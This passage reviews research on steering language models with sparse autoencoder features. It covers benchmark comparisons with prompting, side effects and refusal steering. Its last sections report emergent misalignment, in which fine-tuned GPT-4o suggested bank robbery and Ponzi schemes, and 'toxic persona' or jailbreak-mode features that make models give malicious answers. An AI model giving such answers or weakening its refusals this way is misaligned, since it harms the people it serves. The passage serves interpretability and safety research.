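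The filtered SAE average also covers fewer concepts than the LoRA and ReFT-r1 averages, which include all 500. It leaves out any concept whose feature failed the test, and the remaining concepts may well be easier for every method. A fair comparison would score LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the same concepts.

*From Input to Output* (2026) plots the average steering score against coverage, the share of concepts that a filter keeps. The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, where the unfiltered average was 0.140, close to AxBench's 0.151. The paper's own filter uses a language model to read descriptions of what activates each feature and what amplifying it does. The area under its curve was 30.5% larger than the output-score filter's and 23.2% larger than the unfiltered baseline's, which implies that the output-score filter's area was about 6% smaller than the baseline's.

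This needn't contradict Arad and colleagues, who used a larger model. A strict threshold can leave a handful of features that steer well, while looser thresholds discard good features about as often as bad ones. But the result suggests that filtering by output score helps only if one is willing to give up most of the concepts. Even the better filter's 23% gain is only an increase from 0.140 to about 0.17.

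In a much smaller test, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used AxBench-style scoring on ten niche concepts. The SAE feature scored above zero on only one, "JSON references", even though the researchers used the scores to pick the best strength for each concept. Directions found with their own method expressed the concepts much more often but scored only 0.20 overall, because steering strong enough to express a concept also damaged the text.

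### Clearer labels

Bad labels may be part of the problem, so Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better ones improve steering in Gemma 2 9B. They used their Stack Exchange labels, from eleven forums on subjects from cooking to law. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They steered with these features and scored the results under AxBench's rules.

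On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original SAE results. Prompting on the same labels scored higher. On the concept rating alone, the features scored nearly as well as prompting, so most of prompting's lead comes from steered answers that ignore the request or read badly. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

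The LoRA and feature scores aren't directly comparable. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts at layers 20 and 31, while the features were tested on Stack Exchange topics, such as baseball or dinosaurs, at layers 17 and 32. These topics seem to be easier. Prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. LoRA would probably have improved too if it had been retrained on the new labels. Prompting can be compared with the features directly because both were tested on the same topics, and prompting scored higher.

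However, when Jørgensen and Hansen restored the old automatic labels of the features their method had selected, those features still steered better than random ones. Dropping the output-score step made little difference. The relabelling therefore shows, as AxBench couldn't, that some features that fire reliably on a well-chosen topic also produce it, so picking features by what they detect can sometimes work. Requiring 50 posts per tag may help, since popular topics are more likely to have their own feature. The result may not generalize far, though, since Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope features.

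The judge also made mistakes. In one case, a feature for cavalry brought a horse into an answer about an ambiguous sentence on chicken, and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found that people would often score more generously, but it found no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another. Even so, near misses like the horse probably lower the scores of features more than those of prompts, because a prompt contains the label the judge looks for.

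### Did AxBench use the wrong strengths?

Another possible explanation for the low SAE scores is poor tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each feature. If that were right, it would be a serious handicap, since the strength needed varies a lot between features.

The AxBench paper describes a different procedure, in which Wu and colleagues selected the strength for each method "independently for every concept". They then multiplied it by the maximum activation, which for an SAE is the feature's own maximum, so even the same setting would have steered different features by different amounts. Jin and colleagues, whose method is discussed below, also understand AxBench as tuning the strength for each concept.

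The studies do differ in how much data they used to choose the strength. Wu and colleagues picked each strength from five answers. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths and averaged over repeated splits of the data. When most answers score zero, five may be too few to show which strength is best. If all five score zero at every strength, the choice is arbitrary. More careful tuning could therefore explain part of the improvement, but not in the way Jørgensen and Hansen describe.

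### Has anything overtaken prompting?

Jørgensen and Hansen make the fairer complaint that Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions, as the prompting baseline requires, but not to respond sensibly to a vector added at layer 20. This is no reason to avoid prompts if the goal is just to make the model behave a certain way, but it does mean that a low score for features relative to prompting doesn't prove the features are meaningless.

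Instruction tuning may not fully explain prompting's lead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with directions for concepts built into it. The researchers tested a checkpoint from late in pretraining on 72 random concepts. Steering along the built-in directions gave the highest concept score, 1.072 out of 2, but reduced text quality more than prompting did. Prompting with the concept's label and description had the best harmonic mean of concept score and text quality, at 1.156.

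The first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench doesn't use an SAE. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, FLAS, that takes a description of the concept and shifts each activation in three short steps. The network recomputes the shift after every step and for every token, so the activation's path can curve. Adding a fixed vector is the special case in which the shift never changes. On concepts that were new to the network, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on the 9B model, compared with 1.091 for prompting.

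The lead on the 9B model is small enough that it could be chance, since the uncertainty on the 2B score was about 0.05 either way. On the 2B model, FLAS still scored 0.837 with a single step, so the curved path doesn't explain its lead there. The number of training concepts seems to matter more. The network scored below prompting after training on 1,900 concepts and above it after training on 5,500, whereas a dictionary feature gets no training of this kind.

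Broader tests again favor prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including FLAS and SAE features, on the same two Gemma models. It measured how strongly each method expressed the concept and how much it harmed the model's other abilities. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more harm. Methods that train their intervention generally had better trade-offs than those that don't, a group that includes SAE features.

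Nearly all of these scores come from Gemma 2, a model family from 2024. FLAS scored 0.960 on the newer Qwen3 4B. There is less evidence about SAE features on newer models, and it is not encouraging. When Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features of Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, accuracy on two sets of hard questions stayed the same or fell.

### Steering with many features at once

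Most of the results so far are for steering with one feature at a time. Liu and colleagues' method of adding similar features brought small gains over other methods that use many features. A more ambitious approach uses the whole dictionary to measure the model's activity and work out which combination of features would make it resemble the target.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, starts with one set of texts that have the wanted property and another set for comparison. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i fires on the first set, qᵢ the probability that it fires on the second, and mᵢ the average of the two. The difference between the sets on this feature is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

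jᵢ = H(mᵢ) − ½H(pᵢ) − ½H(qᵢ),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 if the feature fires equally often on both sets and 1 if it always fires on one and never on the other. Adding up jᵢ over all features gives a distance between the two sets.

Morise uses the SAE's weights to estimate how adding a vector would change every firing probability, and so how much it would reduce the distance to the target. The method builds the vector greedily, repeatedly adding the feature that most reduces the estimated distance and readjusting the amounts of the features already chosen. It skips any feature that would move the activations too far from those on a reference set of texts.

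In the main experiment, the model had to write a question about a debate topic, and the vector had to determine what kind of question it was. A language model then sorted the questions into seven types. These are the shares that came out as the intended type on Gemma 2 9B, with 100 features steering at layer 31:

| Type of question | Many-feature vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.800 | 0.975 |
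| Causes | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.925 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.940 | 0.910 |

Steering won on five of the seven types, and the wording of the questions stayed nearly perfect. This is probably the best result for SAE-based steering against a prompt, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Much of the lead comes from questions about scope. Without them, the averages are 0.949 for steering and 0.914 for the prompt. The vectors also took much more preparation than the prompt. Morise built each one from at least 10,000 example questions, after the same judge model had removed those that didn't fit the type. The table also reports steering's best result from a range of strengths, and a prompt has no equivalent setting to adjust.

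The prompt's 0.255 on scope may also be due more to Gemma or the wording than to prompting itself. When Morise had DeepSeek 3.2 write the example questions from a written instruction, the judge accepted about 64% of them on scope.

A simpler SAE method in the same experiment picks the features whose activations differ most between the two sets. Its average at layer 31 was 0.884, also above the prompt's 0.820. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from using many features and many examples, with a smaller contribution from the information theory. The gain also varies by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt scored 0.855 on questions about causes, while Morise's vector scored 0.440.

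A vector of this kind no longer has a name that describes what it controls. In a separate test, six of the ten features that Morise's method ranked highest responded to phrases such as "Thank you for sharing" rather than to the subject of the task. The vector is built from SAE features, but the example texts define the behaviour, as they do for difference-in-means.

### Training features to predict what comes next

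*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) changes how features are learned. An ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct one layer. The paper's method, S2S, trains the features at each layer to predict which features will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. Training starts at the last layer, where the features are trained to predict the model's output, and works backwards, so each feature has some connection, through the later layers, to what the model writes.

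The researchers compared S2S with seven other sparse methods on eight small models. The two tasks were changing the sentiment of a text and raising accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. For every method, they steered at all layers using the difference between each feature's average activation on good examples and its average on bad ones.

Kaneko and colleagues controlled for steering strength unusually carefully. The same strength setting can have a small effect in one dictionary and a large effect in another, so they adjusted each method until it changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence, before comparing the results. S2S came first in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin. On GPT-2 Medium, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.186, compared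 with 0.139 for an ordinary SAE.

Another method that trains its features partly on the model's output usually came second or third, and ordinary SAEs were near the bottom. This fits the earlier observation that the standard loss ignores what the model goes on to write, and suggests that some of the weakness of feature steering comes from that loss rather than from sparse features themselves. But the study has no prompting baseline, so we can't tell how much a better loss would narrow the gap between feature steering and prompting. The truthfulness vectors also came from other TruthfulQA questions, so part of the gain may reflect the style of that test's correct answers.

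### What a prompt cannot do

A user can gradually increase the strength of a steering vector. Yang and colleagues point out that prompting offers no such control. A user can prompt a model to talk a little more about baseball, but can't set how much more.

A user can also turn a steering vector on and off partway through an answer. Morise added a vector at a single token and measured the activity that followed. The vector affected the later layers at that token but had very little effect on the model's internal state at the next one. Steering therefore has to continue for as long as the user wants the effect, and once it stops, little remains apart from the words already written. By contrast, an instruction in the prompt stays in the model's context for the rest of the conversation.

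Like SAE features, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 produce a vector with an adjustable strength and an off switch, and they score higher on AxBench. But with an SAE, nobody has to name the concept in advance. Someone can browse the features that fire on a strange answer, find one that seems responsible for it and try changing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods can't do this, because someone has to choose a concept before collecting examples of it. The benefit is small for a concept that a person can already put into words, since a set of examples costs less than a cent.

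AxBench tests only whether a method can add a concept, not whether it can suppress one. Wu and colleagues mention an encouraging 2024 result on suppression, in which Karvonen and another team used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions in its code. Every alternative they tried either suppressed the expressions no better or did worse on something else. The unwanted behaviour was narrow and easy to recognise, which favours features, because they often miss instances of broader concepts.

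Jørgensen and Hansen think feature steering is most useful in research, as a way to test whether a feature's label is correct. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed such a test when steering with it made the model write about the bridge. A prompt can also make the model write about the bridge, but the response doesn't show what any particular feature does.

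## What else changes when a feature is steered?

Steering with a feature often changes behaviour that its label doesn't describe, and strong steering can make a model much worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers can partly predict which features will have fewer side effects, but for SAE features, most of the evidence comes from much weaker steering than people use in practice.

### Why one push moves many features

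Feature directions in a dictionary overlap, so steering with one feature also moves the activation along others, in proportion to their cosine similarity with it. For the features that Khan and colleagues studied at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the nearest neighbour had an average cosine similarity of 0.39 in a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.55 in one of about 65,000. Adding ten units of a feature therefore moves the activation along its nearest neighbour by about four units on average in the first dictionary and by more than five in the second.

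The later layers then determine how these overlaps affect the model. For small pushes, gradients approximately predict changes in later features, just as they predict changes in the output. Duan uses this approximation. Steering a feature disturbs many later features if its direction lines up with many of their gradients, even if it has few close neighbours in its own dictionary.

Large pushes also cause problems by taking the activation outside its range in training. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests that the resulting internal states may be extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. Rescaling is one likely source of damage. A transformer's components rescale the activation to a standard length before they process it, so a large push shrinks everything else. If the push is at right angles to the original activation and just as long, the original content keeps about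 71% of its strength after rescaling (1/√2). If the push is three times as long, the content keeps about 32% (1/√10). This loss occurs even when the feature doesn't overlap with anything else the model uses.

Ablation has side effects too, as when an absorbed general concept disappears along with a specific one, but most of the experiments amplify features.

### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured the side effects of steering in an early paper, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and looked for features that made the model refuse harmful requests more often. They clamped the most effective one to 10 or 12 and compared this with a system prompt telling the model to consider safety before answering.

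| | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

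Steering also made the model more robust to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. At the higher setting, the attacks' average success rate fell from 55.9% to 32.6%, though the safety prompt lowered it slightly more, to 29.4%.

Some extra refusals of harmless requests are unsurprising, but the loss of knowledge and mathematical ability is harder to explain. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, and at the higher setting the model kept only about a quarter of its margin over guessing. Refusals don't explain the lower scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found none among the benchmark answers. The steered model got more questions wrong in every group of subjects, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Poor reconstruction can't be the cause either, because they added the SAE's reconstruction error back in.

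The damage to benchmark scores was not specific to safety features. As a control, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same model, and this could reduce the scores even more than steering refusal did. In one answer, the steered model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal may be entangled with general ability, but that would not explain the damage from the philosophy feature.

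A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%. These results come from a handful of features in fairly small dictionaries, and a larger dictionary might have offered a more precise feature. O'Brien and colleagues also propose steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky. This would leave most harmless requests unaffected, but the model would still be impaired whenever steering was on.

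### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

In a case study, Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, at factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on a test of medical questions stayed close to normal for all 29 features at factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

Side effects appeared even inside the safe range. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, although someone reading the label might expect a decrease. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. On political questions, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected from its label. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6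 points, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

These side effects may come partly from associations the model has learned, as well as from overlapping directions. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompting had on-target and off-target effects similar to those of feature steering. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in what people write, so a model that has learned this association may shift on both issues whether it is prompted or steered. Features that overlapped less wouldn't remove this kind of side effect.

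Some of the broad effects were helpful. A feature for neutrality and another for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of the bias test. Setting the multiple-perspectives feature to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on the test.

The study covers only 29 features out of millions, relies on multiple-choice questions, and estimates each probability from only ten samples. The researchers also applied steering to the user's question as well as the answer, so some effects may come from the model misreading the question.

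### Replicating the demonstrations

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, object that the safe range shows only where steering does little harm. A feature that did nothing would pass the same test. This is a fair criticism of using benchmark accuracy alone, but some of Anthropic's features did change the model's behavior within the range, as the 50-point shift on abortion shows.

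Using the public Llama Scope SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results of Anthropic's earlier demonstrations. A coffee feature at layer 18 activated on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features for sadness and for making lists also behaved as labelled.

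A feature can have a consistent effect that looks like a side effect because its label describes only part of what it does. One feature at layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but fired on the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Similarly, suppressing a feature labelled as being about exposure to hazards also removed the word "exposure" from advice on photography.

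The effect of strength was also hard to predict. Without steering, the model's answer for its favourite sport was baseball. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the answer was soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced mentions of coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. With a feature for pigeons, the model's example of a bird was the American robin at every reported strength. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers had little effect.

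Ronge and colleagues searched for failures, so their examples don't show how common failures are. They also generated text with some randomness and a single fixed seed. Any small change to the model's activations can alter which word it picks, so the switch from baseball to soccer may be unrelated to tennis. Llama Scope may also have contributed to the failures, since Jørgensen and Hansen had trouble steering Llama 3.1 8B with its features too. The mislabelled features are stronger evidence of unreliability, because their behaviour was consistent.

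### Predicting side effects

Testing every feature for every side effect would take an enormous number of trials, so several groups have tried to predict the effects in advance. Duan sampled 300 features from each of four models, added one unit of each feature's direction at the last token of a text, and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the addition changes the model's scores for possible next tokens, calculated as the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in each text and the mean change. It equals 1 if the scores always change along the same line. Collateral is the number of later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the next-token scores.

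Duan then trained a simple regression to predict these measures from statistics that can be computed without steering, such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is, which other features fire with it, and how strongly its direction favours particular output tokens. For features the regression wasn't trained on, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

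As a practical test, Duan picked the features that the regression rated cleanest and messiest, and steered with them on new texts.

| Model | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral: clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

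Choosing features classed as clean improved both measures only in GPT-2. In Gemma, it reduced collateral effects by about 4%, and those features also differed slightly in the size of their effect.

The best single predictor of collateral also varied by model. It was crowding in GPT-2, but in Llama it was how strongly the direction directly affected the output tokens. Someone with a new model would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features to train the regression before using it to choose among the rest. Duan also used small pushes. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the clean features kept their advantage in stability, but their advantage in collateral weakened. We don't know whether any of the predictions would hold at the strengths that change what a model writes.

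Damage grows with steering strength, and Khan and colleagues found that features in crowded neighbourhoods tend to need less strength to steer refusal. Their data support the idea that the neighbours contribute to the effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as well aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

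Crowding helped to rank features but explained almost none of the variation in the exact strength they needed. It was not a reliable predictor at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, close to the output, and among the features of Qwen3 8B that responded to steering, the correlation was about 0.01. The test for refusals relied on set phrases and missed about 40% of refusals, which probably added noise.

Khan and colleagues report that a crowded feature needs a smaller push, but Duan reports that in GPT-2 it disturbs more features for a push of a given size. Nobody has yet measured whether crowded or uncrowded features disturb more others when each is pushed just hard enough to produce the same behaviour.

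*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects in the generated text, over the widest range of steering strengths that kept the text coherent. It used difference-in-means vectors instead of SAE features. For 67 behaviours in three models, a language model scored how much steering towards one behaviour changed each of the others. Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a significant effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so these effects don't come from steering in just any direction. Much of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse.

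Cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that two vectors have a single similarity score, but their side effects depend on which one is used to steer. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs.

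Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how steering changes activations later in the model. They used ordinary, unsteered text to fit a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers later, and a probe rⱼ that detects behaviour j there. Their forecast for the effect of a steering vector v on behaviour j is (Wv) · rⱼ. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less accurate about size, and knowing only which behaviours are easily disturbed was a better guide to the largest effects.

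The same calculation would work with an SAE feature's decoder direction in place of v, but Ong and colleagues didn't try it. For now, low overlap with a safety-related direction is poor evidence that steering is safe, because similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the effect on refusal in their data.

### Building a vector from its effects

Instead of predicting the side effects of a given feature, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, look for a vector that has the effect they want. Their method, SAE-targeted steering, uses the SAE to measure what steering does:

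1. They add a vector x at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and let the model write many short texts.
2. They run those texts back through the model without steering, and record the average activation of each SAE feature. Subtracting the averages for unsteered texts gives a list of effects, y.
3. They repeat this for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fit a linear rule that predicts effects from vectors: ŷ = xM + b.

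The measurements show that a feature's effect can differ a lot from what it detects. For example, one feature fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it mostly increases features for the digits of years, which tend to come next.

To target feature j, Chalnev and colleagues take column j of M, written Mⱼ, and build

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖.

The first term is the direction that most increases feature j according to the rule. The second term subtracts a direction associated with the changes that steering tends to cause regardless of which vector is used. The result, s, is then rescaled to length one.

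The penalty for effects on other features comes from the training data, since the first term has no explicit penalty for them. Chalnev and colleagues set the strength of each of the 50,000 vectors so that it made the model's text prediction worse by the same amount. A vector that disturbed many features reached this limit at a low strength, so its effect on feature j looked small. When they tried to solve directly for a vector that changed only feature j, the average score was 0.120, slightly below that of ordinary feature steering.

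They tested the method on nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text matched the topic and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages at the best strength for each topic:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
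| SAE-targeted steering | 0.360 | 0.338 |

The gain over ordinary feature steering is large, particularly on the smaller model. The advantage over difference-in-means is less consistent on the 9B model, where difference-in-means won on four topics and tied on a fifth. The method's coherence scores may also be inflated. Subtracting the second term raised coherence above the unsteered model's, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may have given higher scores because the subtraction introduced extra proper nouns.

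More importantly, the test could miss side effects because it covers only 32-token continuations of "I think" by models without instruction tuning. A text can be coherent and on topic even if the model has lost much of its ability in mathematics, the kind of damage O'Brien and colleagues found. The method also measures side effects only through the SAE, so it would miss changes in anything the SAE's dictionary leaves out. At very high steering strengths, the texts about London narrowed to fashion shows and art exhibitions.

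A more recent remedy changes the model instead of the vector. *STR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) replaces the feed-forward block at the steered layer with a sparse substitute trained to keep chosen behaviours unchanged during steering. On two Gemma 3 models, this reduced the loss of safety caused by one type of learned steering vector by roughly two-thirds, including on test sets not used in training. The substitute is trained on examples of the behaviour to preserve, so someone has to anticipate the side effect beforehand.

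## Have features controlled behaviour that matters for safety?

In experiments, researchers have used single features to make well-behaved models give malicious answers and to make misaligned models behave well again. But there is little evidence that features do this better than directions found by simpler methods. SAE features have mostly done worse than a plain linear probe at detecting harmful requests.

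### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

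To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. The search had four steps:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. They added each of these features' directions to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
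3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly at those settings.

The strongest of the ten features fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted persona. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

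They propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to as well. One experiment supports this directly, because steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones.

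This is probably the best evidence that a feature can control something important, because the intervention worked in both directions and across several separately fine-tuned models. But Wang and colleagues chose and scored the features on the same 44 prompts, which inflates the scores of the features they chose. The limit on incoherent answers is also a weak test of whether the steered model kept its knowledge and mathematical ability, which O'Brien and colleagues found were damaged by refusal steering.

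No single feature controls misalignment as a whole. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while one of the sarcasm features increased falsehoods.

Further fine-tuning was an easier remedy than steering. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on correct code for 35 steps, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%.

### The same test on open models

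In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. They then read the labels of the features whose activations differed most and picked 25 to 39 candidates per model.

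They then steered the models fine-tuned on good advice and collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. As OpenAI did, they limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

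| Model | Candidates that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers, strongest feature | Incoherent answers at that setting | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 9.6% | 25.4% to 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 10.0% | 16.7% to 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 2.5% | 22.9% to 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 9.6% | 20.7% to 26.7% |

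The Gemma 3 feature fires on attempts to jailbreak the assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode, so it closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature. A second Gemma 2 feature, for grandiose villainous declarations, also reached about 35%, and only 3.5% of answers were incoherent.

However, four out of five candidates failed despite having relevant labels, and how much fine-tuning had raised a feature's activation did not predict how well it would steer. The labels were a better guide. On the three smaller models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with random features from the same pool. The best rates for the random features averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the candidates chosen by label.

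Steering also often reduced misalignment substantially. In all three fields, subtracting the Gemma 2 feature for villainous declarations cut misaligned answers from 17–28% to under 1%. Adding a feature that harmful training had weakened could have a similar effect. In Llama after the medical training, adding a feature for the assistant's claims about its role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

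Features that cause misalignment strongly aren't always the best at removing it. A Gemma 3 feature for dystopian science fiction about AI caused misalignment in only 4.4% of answers, but subtracting it reduced the rate to between 4% and 9% in every field. Subtracting the much stronger jailbreak feature left 16% of the legal model's answers misaligned. Subtracting Qwen's strongest feature reduced the rate from 25.4% to 4.2% in the medical model but only from 21.3% to 17.9% in the legal one. The security models were the hardest to repair. In Llama, the most effective of the subtracted features left 8.3% of answers misaligned and raised the share of incoherent answers from 17.9% to 22.9%.

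Both teams subtracted a fixed amount of the feature's direction at every token. This probably helped, because ablation would have had no effect on tokens where the feature was inactive.

### Detecting harmful intent

Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a much more discouraging result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task that matters outside interpretability research: detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. To make the task hard, they included harmful requests with jailbreaks and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. The final test used new datasets, new jailbreaks and new ways of putting harmful text in harmless requests.

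The researchers expected SAE features to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to use accidental patterns.

Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Single SAE features did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Groups of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

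Part of the problem was reconstruction error. The SAE discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

A result on one task could be due to chance, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. To test whether SAE probes would help someone choosing a classifier, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on each task, picked the best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and chose again. With plenty of data, they chose the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

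SAE probes also didn't help when data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they were no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on eight datasets whose test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language.

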